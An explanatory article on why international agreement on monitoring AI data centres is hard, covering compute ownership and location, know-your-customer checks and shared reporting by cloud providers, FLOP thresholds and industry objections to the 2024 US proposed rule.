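# Why international agreement on monitoring AI data centres is hard

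## What would be monitored, and whose agreement is needed?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of processors made for artificial intelligence. Companies use these centres to train AI models and to run the finished models for users. Under many proposals for governing advanced AI, the companies that run the centres would check who their large customers are and report large uses of computing power, and governments would share the reports with one another. Many parties would have to agree to this, because the machines may be in one country, belong to investors in another and serve a customer in a third. Each country's government has its own laws and its own reasons for wanting to know what the machines are used for, or for keeping others from knowing.

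Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry's hardware, counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The largest on its list in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. Its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), about what a city the size of San Diego needs. The smallest sites on the list draw less than 50 MW.

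### Why training happens in a few large buildings

*Compute* is the usual word for the processing power that trains or runs AI systems, and an *AI chip* is a processor built for that work. The industry's standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a training run's total FLOP measures how much computing it used.

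Training a large model takes roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 chip working at 40% of its peak would need about 4,000 years to do this, and 16,000 of them would need three months. The chips also have to work together closely. In the common set-up, each chip processes its own share of the training data and calculates a small correction to the model, and the chips then pool their corrections before any of them can take the next step. Slow connections leave very expensive hardware idle, so developers put the chips side by side where they can. They can also link chips in several buildings, but this slows training somewhat and means that a large run no longer happens in one place.

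Large AI data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre list describes what to look for in satellite photographs: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. In the United States, the diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and many local authorities publish these permits online. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

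The case for overseeing AI through its hardware rests on more than visibility from space. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared compute with AI's other technical inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold and an official can count. A handful of companies also control key steps in making chips. The researchers acknowledged that this approach has limits, because better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, and some dangerous specialised models may never need much.

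Chips differ in computing power, so counting them requires a common unit. One such unit is the *H100-equivalent*, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. US export rules use a different measure, *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. *Aggregate TPP* is the total for a group of chips. Both units are based on peak ratings, but a chip's actual performance varies with the task.

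### The parties to one rented machine

Suppose an Indian laboratory is training a model on a rack of H100s in Johor, in southern Malaysia, where at least one site on Epoch AI's list already operates. Eight parties are involved, each tied to a different country.

| Party | What it does | In the example | What it can normally know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host country | Governs the place where the data centre stands | Malaysia | Whatever its law lets it demand |
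| Building owner | Owns the land and the shell, and leases them out | A Singaporean property fund | Who the tenant is |
| Operator | Runs the data centre, whether or not it owns the chips | A Japanese telecoms company | Which machines are there and how much power they draw |
| Chip owner | Holds title to the chips | An Irish company set up by investors | Who leases the chips, and where they should be |
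| Compute provider | Rents computing power to others, usually as a cloud service | A Dutch cloud company | Accounts, bills and basic data on how hard the chips work |
| Reseller | Takes capacity from a provider and rents it on | An American cloud company | Its own customer's name and bill |
| Customer | Signs the contract and pays | A firm registered in Dubai | What it ordered and for whom |
| Developer | Trains the model | The Indian laboratory | What the model is and what went into it |

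The Dubai firm may have a separate *beneficial owner*, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls a customer. Because an American company designed the chips, US export rules may still apply to them in Johor. A national rule like this, which binds people or companies in other countries, is called an *extraterritorial rule*.

This case is invented, but real data centres divide ownership and use in most of the same ways. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership says that outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site, and that Microsoft gets some capacity from *neoclouds* (smaller, newer cloud companies that focus on AI) and rents it to its own customers. Oracle leases its data centres, and its AI cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

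If the Dutch provider checks its customer, it finds a well-known American cloud company with its accounts in order, and the check goes no further. Only that reseller can name the Dubai firm, and only the Dubai firm can name the laboratory. The Japanese operator has physical access to the rack but no contract with anyone who knows what the rack is used for.

Google is at the other extreme. It owns chips, rents some of them out, and trains its own models on others through Google DeepMind. Checking the customer achieves little when the customer is part of the same company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by defining "compute provider" more broadly than the table above does. Its definition includes companies such as Meta that mainly supply themselves, so that a developer cannot avoid a duty by calling its use internal.

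### Where, who and what for

"Monitoring" can mean knowing where the machines are, who uses them, or what the users do with them. People can accept any one of these and refuse the others.

Location matters most for export control. The United States restricts which AI chips may go to China, but the restriction achieves little if nobody checks that chips sold elsewhere stay there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Testing such a claim requires delivery records and a count of machines, but no information about customers. The chip owner has to provide the records, and the operator has to let someone in to count the machines. If that person works for a foreign government, the host country has to agree as well.

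Governments would use *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks to find out who uses the machines. These checks require a provider to establish who its customer is, who owns or controls that customer, and what the service is for. An exporting government wants them because a company that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them. A safety regulator wants them to learn which companies could train the most capable models, and so which ones to hold to its rules. The 2023 US executive order on AI was closer to the exporter's concern, since it asked providers to identify only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers who use compute on the scale of the leading developers, because a dangerous model can also come from a domestic company. Both versions depend on every provider and reseller in the chain doing the checks, and on what information the customer's own country lets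 them pass on.

It is harder to establish what a customer does with the machines. Heim and colleagues argue that, without reading the customer's files, a provider could probably use billing records and basic hardware data to tell whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute it has used. That would be enough to apply a *reporting threshold*, the amount of computing power above which the provider must report a customer or a job. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Under *shared reporting*, operators or providers would pass their records of large customers and large jobs to a government or joint body, which would let other participants use them. This sharing raises concerns about the developer's commercial secrets, the customer's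 privacy and the interests of governments that may themselves be customers.

Checking a treaty is the most demanding purpose of monitoring, because governments that distrust each other want assurance that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run. A list of declared machines can't give them that if there are undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only two include know-your-customer (KYC) checks by compute providers. This is probably because an inspector with access to the chips can examine a job regardless of who the customer is. "Monitoring data centres" therefore involves quite different demands in the two debates. A cloud company that would accept a customer questionnaire may well refuse a resident inspector. Governments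 may also object to foreigners reading their companies' customer lists, even if they accept a registry of chips at home.

### How much there is, and who owns it

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and had identified the facilities that house about 15% of them. The unit needs correcting. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives the 20.2 million as H100-equivalents sold through 2025, so the number of physical chips is different. Combining Epoch AI's published estimates gives roughly this division at the end of 2025:

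| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 million | 5–6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The top three rows add up to 15.7 million, so the compute "traced to an owner" almost certainly belongs to seven American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) shows that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and more than four times what all Chinese companies together have bought officially. Ownership has also become more concentrated, with the share held by the five companies in the top row rising from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures.

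Smuggling makes the figures in the lower rows less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. It assumes that none of these came out of the big American buyers' share, so they must come out of the "everyone else" row. At the top of the range, they would make up almost half of that row.

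The companies that own AI computing power are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of their compute. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 8% of the world total, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Much of it ranks posts and advertisements, adds AI features to search engines or serves ordinary cloud customers. Anyone monitoring for a dangerous training run would therefore have to find a small number of jobs among a great many harmless ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) began to publish estimates of who uses compute, rather than who owns it, only in September 2026, and it covers five developers.

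### Which countries host it

The share of the world's AI compute whose location is publicly known has risen quickly, probably in large part because Epoch AI has put more effort into the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 15%. By one count it was 26% in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put it at 44%, across 86 sites, in September. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so nobody outside the industry can say with confidence whether the share is a third or three-quarters. Some of the remaining compute is at sites below 100 MW, which draw less attention and could add up to a lot. Even when a site has been found, it may be unclear who uses it, because the rental deals are often secret.

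Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimates that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. That figure covers data centres of every kind and predates most of the AI building boom. It was probably too low even then, because companies' private data centres and Chinese facilities were missing from the data. Still, it gives the order of magnitude. Hundreds of sites, perhaps a couple of thousand by now, are large enough to matter individually, and Epoch AI's list included 99 of them in late 2026.

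Estimates of each country's share are less reliable. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which draws on an Epoch AI database of GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips), gives the United States 77.6% of the computing capacity it mapped and China 10.8%. Only 482 of the 786 clusters in the database had both a confirmed location and performance data, so a country that publishes little will appear to have less capacity than it does. Ownership figures cannot replace the missing data, because American cloud companies often build abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026.

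*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) splits the question of which country has the compute into three: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. It examines these for nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. By these tests, the Johor rack is Malaysian by territory and American by chip, while its ownership is split between Singapore and Ireland. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the study's overall finding that resources are concentrated in a few regions and a handful of cloud providers, with a single chip maker behind nearly all of it. Each of the three levels gives some government leverage, and so a claim to a say in monitoring. For example, Malaysia can send an inspector to Johor, and Washington can threaten to stop the next delivery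 of chips.

### Seven companies and a long tail

Judged by ownership alone, agreement looks easy. The seven companies at the top of the table hold 78% of the world's AI compute, and all have their headquarters in the United States. If they all signed and included their foreign sites, *coverage*, the share of the world's AI compute inside a monitoring arrangement, could start at about 78%.

The remaining operators are numerous and mostly small. Epoch AI knows of dozens of neoclouds at least, and CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. This group overlaps with the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which companies mostly own but which governments outside the United States promote to have AI capacity of their own. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, chiefly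 from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. A government that promotes such projects would have to impose checks on operators it is trying to help grow.

Small operators matter partly because they have enough chips between them to train important models. Their 3.36 million H100-equivalents are more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 and would make about 210 clusters of the size in the earlier calculation, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. In practice the chips are scattered, and nobody could assemble more than a fraction of them. The threshold determines how small an operator a monitor has to cover. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in a couple of servers. Anthony Aguirre's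 2025 proposal starts at 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 500 H100s at their 8-bit peak. Either threshold would cover many small operators.

Customers can also move to the smaller providers in the tail. *Leakage* is the movement of customers or machines to places outside an arrangement because of it. A developer who does not want to answer a provider's questions needs only one provider that does not ask them. For this reason, Heim and colleagues, who favour giving providers these duties, say that the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The level of participation at which an arrangement works is its *critical mass*. The same term can mean the level at which joining becomes worthwhile for those still outside, and the two levels can differ. The seven American companies account for most of the volume, and one government has authority over all of them. But preventing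 leakage requires the consent of dozens of smaller operators and of the governments behind them, some of which have staked public money or prestige on having AI capacity that the US government does not control.

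## How would customer checks and shared reporting work?

Compute providers charge for chips by the hour, so they know which chips each customer had and for how long. From this they can estimate how much computing the customer did. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses this fact to propose a scheme in which the US government would require American providers to check their largest customers, much as governments already require banks to check theirs. An international version would need the same steps and a good deal of agreement between governments.

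### Whom to check, and what to ask

The scheme would not affect most cloud customers. Egan and Heim would apply it only above a threshold in total FLOP, and they suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time. Their developers could afford the administrative costs, since GPT-4 alone cost an estimated $50 million to train.

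A customer approaching the threshold would first have to show that it is a real company, with proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of its directors. It would then name its key staff and beneficial owners, and give each person's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number. Egan and Heim use a US Treasury rule that defines a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control over the company, or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against government registers. Most companies should have the documents ready, because their banks ask for them too.

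The customer would also say in general terms what the computing is for. If the customer rents capacity to others, the provider would look into those sub-tenants where that seems relevant. In the Johor example, the Dutch provider would have to ask the American reseller about the firm in Dubai, even though the reseller keeps good accounts.

A customer's stated purpose is the hardest answer to check because, unlike a tax number, it can't be looked up in a register. Egan and Heim propose that the provider keep monitoring the customer's computing use in broad terms after the contract starts. The provider would ask about the purpose again if the customer's orders outgrew the project it had described, or if it had said it would run a finished model and the chips behaved as they do in training.

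The provider would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those matching a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having board members with ties to a country of concern, using money of unclear origin, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. A well-known developer with clear ownership and an ordinary order might never appear in a report. This is good enough for catching export-control evasion, but a safety regulator or treaty partner who wants to know about every large training run would need a wider rule that requires a report on every customer above the threshold.

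### Counting to 10²⁵

Suppose the Indian laboratory outgrows its rack in Johor and rents 10,000 H100s there for 40 days, this time directly from the Dutch provider. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit rate. No real job keeps a chip at its peak, so the provider assumes 40%:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

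10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

On a customer's bill, this comes to 6.9 million chip-hours, which would take a single rack of 32 H100s about 25 years. Egan and Heim suggest setting warnings below the threshold, for example at 50% and 80% of it.

| Day | Chip-hours used | Estimated FLOP | What the provider does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the start | 0 | 0 | Notices the size of the order, works out that it will cross the threshold and begins the check. Reports the customer if it fits a high-risk profile |
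| 14 to 15 | 3.5 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | Gets a first warning from its billing system and confirms that the check is under way |
| 23 | 5.6 million | 8 × 10²⁴ | Gets a second warning and demands any missing documents |
| 29 | 6.9 million | 10²⁵ | Cuts off access if the check is still incomplete. Otherwise records the crossing, and reports it if the wider duty applies |

In practice the provider would almost always notice a large customer before the first day. An order for 10,000 scarce chips goes through a sales team rather than a website, and the team wants to know who the buyer is, if only to be sure of payment. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. The running count is for customers who start small and keep adding chips.

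That expectation is reasonable for training but less so for running finished models. A company that serves a chatbot from 1,000 H100s would use 10²⁵ FLOP in about 289 days without training anything. Egan and Heim limited their proposal to development and left large-scale use of finished models for later, so the provider needs either a way to distinguish development from use or a rule about the period over which it counts FLOP.

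Chip-hours also give only a rough upper limit on the compute used to train any single model. Developers use a lot of compute on experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that the total, including experiments, is perhaps two to four times what the final training run takes. Our laboratory could therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29 while working on a model that needs only a quarter of that. Crossing the threshold is a good reason to ask the laboratory what it is training, but it does not prove that any single model used that much compute.

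The laboratory could also try to avoid notice by opening four accounts with 2,500 chips each. By day 29, each account would have used only a quarter of the threshold. Egan and Heim expect providers to use their existing fraud detection to link such accounts. Adding up a customer's use across several providers is harder, because no single company has all the records.

### What each role requires the provider to know

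A provider could do more than count and check. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for it: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the building, machines and network so that nobody can steal a model or disrupt its use. It has to know its own weak points and who has access to what, but very little about the customer's work. Heim and colleagues judge that today's usual measures stop opportunists if the customer also takes care, but would fail against state-backed hackers.

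A *record keeper* needs the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, the hardware it ordered and the hours it used. Providers already collect all of this for billing and fraud prevention. Customers can fake some of the personal details, but they can hardly alter the billing data. Heim and colleagues also distinguish keeping records from sharing them. A provider could hold most of its records until a government lawfully requests them, and send reports unprompted only for something like a large training run. Much of the argument over shared reporting is about what providers should have to report unprompted.

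The *verifier* has to know whether what the customer says about itself and its job is true. The document checks described above would cover identity. To check the job, the provider would compare the customer's declaration with traces that the hardware leaves. A large training run in 2024 would typically occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with a regular pattern of traffic between the machines and little traffic to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software told AI jobs apart across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy, but they don't consider this conclusive. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and even 5% of customers might be too many to report wrongly to a regulator. A customer could also disguise the pattern, though this would probably slow training.

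These traces cannot show some things, such as which data went into a model. *Confidential computing* might help, because a sealed part of the chip keeps the job private but can issue a trustworthy statement about it. The customer could then prove one fact without revealing anything else. The method still needs development for this use, and for now it mainly makes monitoring harder, since providers sell it as a guarantee that they cannot see customers' jobs.

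As an *enforcer*, the provider has to know which customer broke a rule and what it has the authority to do about it. Providers routinely close accounts, but today they cannot block one model while leaving the rest of the account running, because they would have to see which model it was. Egan and Heim would have the provider refuse service in three clear cases: the customer reaches the threshold without completing the check, the government orders a stop, or the customer is on the US export blacklist and has no licence. They also allow for requiring customers to confirm that they follow safety and cybersecurity standards, if the government makes those standards compulsory.

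### From one country to many

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes customer checks in a global plan to let governments halt any training run above an agreed limit, a more drastic aim than Egan and Heim's. The plan also includes limits built into the chips and caps on chip production. Large cloud companies would verify every user above a compute threshold, record their intended use, confirm that it complies with safety rules, and report suspicious activity. Unverified users would get no compute above the threshold. Penalties would range from fines to bans and criminal prosecution.

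This proposal is fairly clear about the provider's job but much less clear about what governments would have to settle among themselves, beginning with who imposes the duty. Al Ramiah and colleagues say either governments or an international regulator would do it. Under national laws, each country can interpret the duty in its own way, while an international regulator would first need its members to grant it powers. Under either arrangement, the participants would have to agree on at least six matters.

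The participants have to agree on a common threshold for customer checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't set one, though they mention 10²⁵ FLOP as the sort of figure that appears in regulatory proposals. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, while the 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, used 10²⁶. The laboratory's 10,000 chips would reach the lower threshold in about one month and the higher one in nine and a half. The participants also have to decide whether to count the computation used for one model or for everything a customer does, and over what period.

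Providers need a common record format because even honest ones can count the same job very differently. If a provider counts every rented hour at the chip's full peak, the laboratory crosses the threshold on day 12. If it assumes 34% of the peak, as Heim and colleagues do in an example, the laboratory crosses on day 34. Using the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit one would halve either time. The format also needs to define "beneficial owner" carefully. Under a 25% rule, five founders who each held 20% of the shares would all go unnamed unless one of them had substantial control.

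Proposals differ on who would receive the reports. Under Egan and Heim's proposal they go to the US government, while Al Ramiah and colleagues refer only to "oversight bodies". For the laboratory's order, the candidates include Malaysia as the host country, the Netherlands as the provider's home and India as the customer's. Heim and colleagues suggest that, among close allies, the provider could report to the customer's government, which would pass some of the information to the US government. This would ease the privacy problem, but it relies on a government to report candidly on companies it may be proud of. In the longer term, Egan and Heim envisage an intergovernmental body that would share information about risks and align national standards.

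**Who may see the records.** Al Ramiah and colleagues do not settle this either. If competitors and other governments learned that a laboratory had booked 10,000 chips for 40 days, they could work out roughly how large its next model will be and when to expect it. Providers have their own reasons to worry about such disclosures. Heim and colleagues favour need-to-know access, with anonymous totals for following general trends and detailed records reserved for investigations. A common rule would have to specify who decides that an investigation is justified. A government that suspects a rival will not be satisfied with totals the rival has compiled.

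Someone has to audit the provider to confirm that it does its checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators inspect its customer files, usage logs and system settings, but don't say which country's regulators. Heim and colleagues add spot checks and a register of chip sales, so that an inspector could ask why a provider that bought 50,000 chips accounts for only 30,000. Egan and Heim warn that regulators would at first know much less about the technology than the companies they inspect. If each government audits only its own providers, other governments also have to trust that it wants to find problems.

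To limit how many refused customers move to another provider, the participants have to decide whether one provider's refusal binds all the others. They also need a way for customers to appeal against mistakes and a common list of customers to turn away. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest aligning the checks with "global sanction lists" and name two, the US Treasury's and the UN Security Council's. The US government alone decides who goes on the first, but China and Russia can block additions to the second. Heim and colleagues consider withholding advanced chips from countries that refuse to take part, which works only while the United States and its allies control the supply.

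The first two matters are mostly technical, and specialists could probably settle them in a few meetings. The other four determine which governments gain information and power over the others. This scheme largely leaves those four open, so it describes well what a provider should do but cannot yet serve as the text of an agreement.

### Ageing thresholds and developers without a provider

Some weaknesses would remain even if every government signed. The threshold is fixed, but training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the laboratory's 10,000 chips could train it in under four days. A counter set at 10²⁵ would not flag it. Lowering the threshold to match would cover anyone who rents 1,000 H100s for 36 days, including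 many more harmless customers.

Egan and Heim therefore want regular reviews, and they note that the right figure could also rise if society becomes better at coping with powerful models. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts run a broad set of ability tests, which would let them adjust the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier score with less compute. They admit that the tests are imprecise and would need a wide safety margin. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold, and the Commission can change it without a full vote in the European Parliament. A group of sovereign states would have to renegotiate every revision unless it agreed on a similar shortcut at the start.

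A developer that owns its data centre has no customer to check. Egan and Heim left open whether to include in-house computing, which they thought would probably require new legal powers for the US government. Heim and colleagues include it by definition, but that still leaves no independent company to check the developer. Customer checks work because the provider and the customer are separate companies, and the provider has something to lose by lying on the customer's behalf. At Google or Meta, the same company can use the chips, keep the log and write the report. Heim and colleagues have similar concerns about close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, since both partners profit from fast progress and could gain from false reports. Their remedies include extra outside scrutiny, a channel for whistleblowers and rules that keep the two partners independent.

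Al Ramiah and colleagues address this in another part of their plan, which tracks each advanced chip from the factory onwards. Certified outside auditors would visit the AI laboratories and large data centres that hold these chips, sometimes unannounced, and compare the usage logs with the owner's declarations. This could work where there is no customer, but it replaces the customer check with a site inspection.

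The EU instead puts a duty on the developer. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The word has a different meaning in "compute provider".

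A developer normally knows well in advance that a run will cross the threshold, because developers plan their training carefully and set aside the compute beforehand, according to the Act's recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. If our laboratory has booked its 10,000 chips for one big run and intends to sell the model in Europe, its two weeks begin when it knows that the run will cross the threshold, which may be the day it signs the contract rather than day 29.

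This duty applies regardless of who owns the data centre, so it covers Google and Meta as well as developers that rent. Its weakness is that the Commission depends on the developer's own count. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, but only once it knows about the model. The Dutch provider has billing records that could be used to check the laboratory's figure, but Article 52 does not require the provider to send them to anyone.

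## Why do operators resist customer checks and shared reporting?

In January 2024, the US government proposed requiring compute providers to check their customers and report on them, and asked for comments. It received 522 submissions, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). In submissions that spring, Amazon, Microsoft and several trade bodies explained in detail why they opposed the duties. They had an interest in making the duties look costly and harmful, but they also know best what their own systems record, and some of their objections are sound.

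### The US proposal of January 2024

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) combined two presidential orders with different aims. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 called for identity checks to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and drop them before investigators arrive. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

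The proposal covered both paid and free-trial access to *infrastructure as a service*, meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software.

| | Customer identification | Reports on AI training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Order 13984; Order 14110 adds foreign resellers | Order 14110 |
| Whom it concerns | All customers, in order to find the foreign ones | Foreign customers training a large model that could help with cyberattacks |
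| What the provider does | Collects names, addresses, payment details, emails, phone numbers and internet addresses; verifies foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Reports who the customer is, the estimated number of operations, the dates, training practices and the customer's cybersecurity record |
| Timing | Keeps records for two years after an account closes or was last used; certifies its programme every year | Reports within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it |
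| Way out | An exemption for providers with an approved programme against abuse | None |

American providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same checks, and to cut off any that refused. The proposal set no compute threshold for the training reports. Instead, the Commerce Department would later publish the "technical conditions" for a reportable model and update them as the technology changed.

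In the Johor example, these duties would probably fall on the American reseller, because the proposal covers Americans who resell computing as well as those who own the machines. The reseller would have to identify the Dubai firm and its beneficial owner, and to report the Indian laboratory's training run if it had reason to know about it. But when the laboratory later rents 10,000 chips directly from the Dutch provider, no American company is in the chain, so nobody has to report anything.

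### Twenty minutes per account

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the Bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 providers, while the high one also counts all 1,812 American telecoms resellers, although most of them probably do not resell computing. Each identity check would take an employee about 20 minutes and cost $39.

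The high estimate assumes 1,000 new accounts per company each year, which is probably far too few for the largest providers. At 20 minutes per account, a provider that opened a million accounts a year would spend about 333,000 working hours and $39 million. CCIA, whose members include major American cloud companies, points out in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that a provider must also question everyone to find out who is foreign. BSA (2024), a software trade body whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, adds that staff would have to read documents in many languages and trace the owners of every company, however harmless.

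This is a good argument against checking every account, but a poor one against checking only the largest. If a lawyer spent two full weeks checking the Indian laboratory, at the Bureau's assumed rate of $157 an hour, the check would cost $12,560. Even at a dollar per chip-hour, the 6.9 million chip-hours that take the laboratory to the threshold would bring in $6.9 million, so the check would cost less than 0.2% of the revenue. In the Bureau's figures, handling reports from resellers and reports on AI training makes up only about 9% of the total cost, at both ends of the range. Most of the cost comes from trying to catch hackers, who may need only a few cheap servers.

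The same mismatch weakens another common objection, that the checks would not work. CCIA warned that criminals would use stolen identities and disguised internet addresses, and cited a presidential advisory committee's fear that the trade in stolen identities would grow to meet the demand. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology also questioned whether identity checks would deter abuse, and saw more promise in the alternative, programmes that look for abusive behaviour. A hacker can easily rent one server under a stolen name, but ordering 10,000 H100s that way is much harder because a sales team will want to meet the buyer. A front company with genuine papers could still get through, so the check has to identify the beneficial owner.

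Several trade bodies also saw the mismatch. BSA asked the government to write separate rules for the two orders. It accepted that know-your-customer requirements could "play an important role" if they focused on the most capable models.

### What providers already know from billing

Supporters of customer checks answer complaints about the burden by saying that providers already meter every customer's use for billing. They are right about part of what the 2024 proposal asked for.

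| Item in the training report | Does the provider already have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Name, address and payment details | Yes, as the customer gave them |
| Internet addresses used to manage the account | Yes |
| Beneficial owner | Usually not; it must ask and then check |
| Type of AI chip | Yes |
| Number of operations | It can make a rough estimate from chip-hours |
| Start and end of the training run | It knows the rental dates, but not when training starts |
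| Training practices | No |
| How the customer protects its model, and any breaches in the past four years | No |

Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, reach much the same conclusion. Providers know the basic account details and can see heavy use, but for the last two items they would have to rely on what customers told them. BSA says many contracts forbid providers from looking at customers' data except in narrow circumstances. A provider that wanted to know about a customer's security breaches would have to send a questionnaire, and it could not check most of the answers.

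BSA also says providers lack the technical ability to tell why a customer is using a lot of compute. Heim and colleagues were more optimistic about distinguishing training a model from running a finished one. Both could be right, since BSA was describing what providers do now and Heim and colleagues were drawing on early research.

Billing data therefore makes it cheap and practical for operators to meet a duty to report how much compute a customer used, but it helps little with a duty to report what the customer used it for. BSA proposed a rule close to the first kind that would cover only foreign customers with access to a defined amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP.

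### Who else gets to see the records

Providers that have the records may still be unwilling to share them, partly because they contain sensitive information about customers. The size and dates of a booking reveal something about a developer's next model. The proposal also covered training practices and past breaches, which a developer might not disclose even to its own investors. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Emmanuel Macron in which French AI experts raised concerns about trade secrets and warned that the American plan could "reinforce American dominance". France would have been sending the US government details about its own leading developer, Mistral AI, whose main competitors are American.

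Providers also have secrets of their own. The proposal would have made them describe their services and foreign customer base and report how many customers they have. BSA objected that this would do nothing to stop hackers and would weaken the US government's position when it protests against other governments' requests for similar information. The objection is persuasive, since a monitor looking for large training runs needs to know about a few large customers and has little use for the total number.

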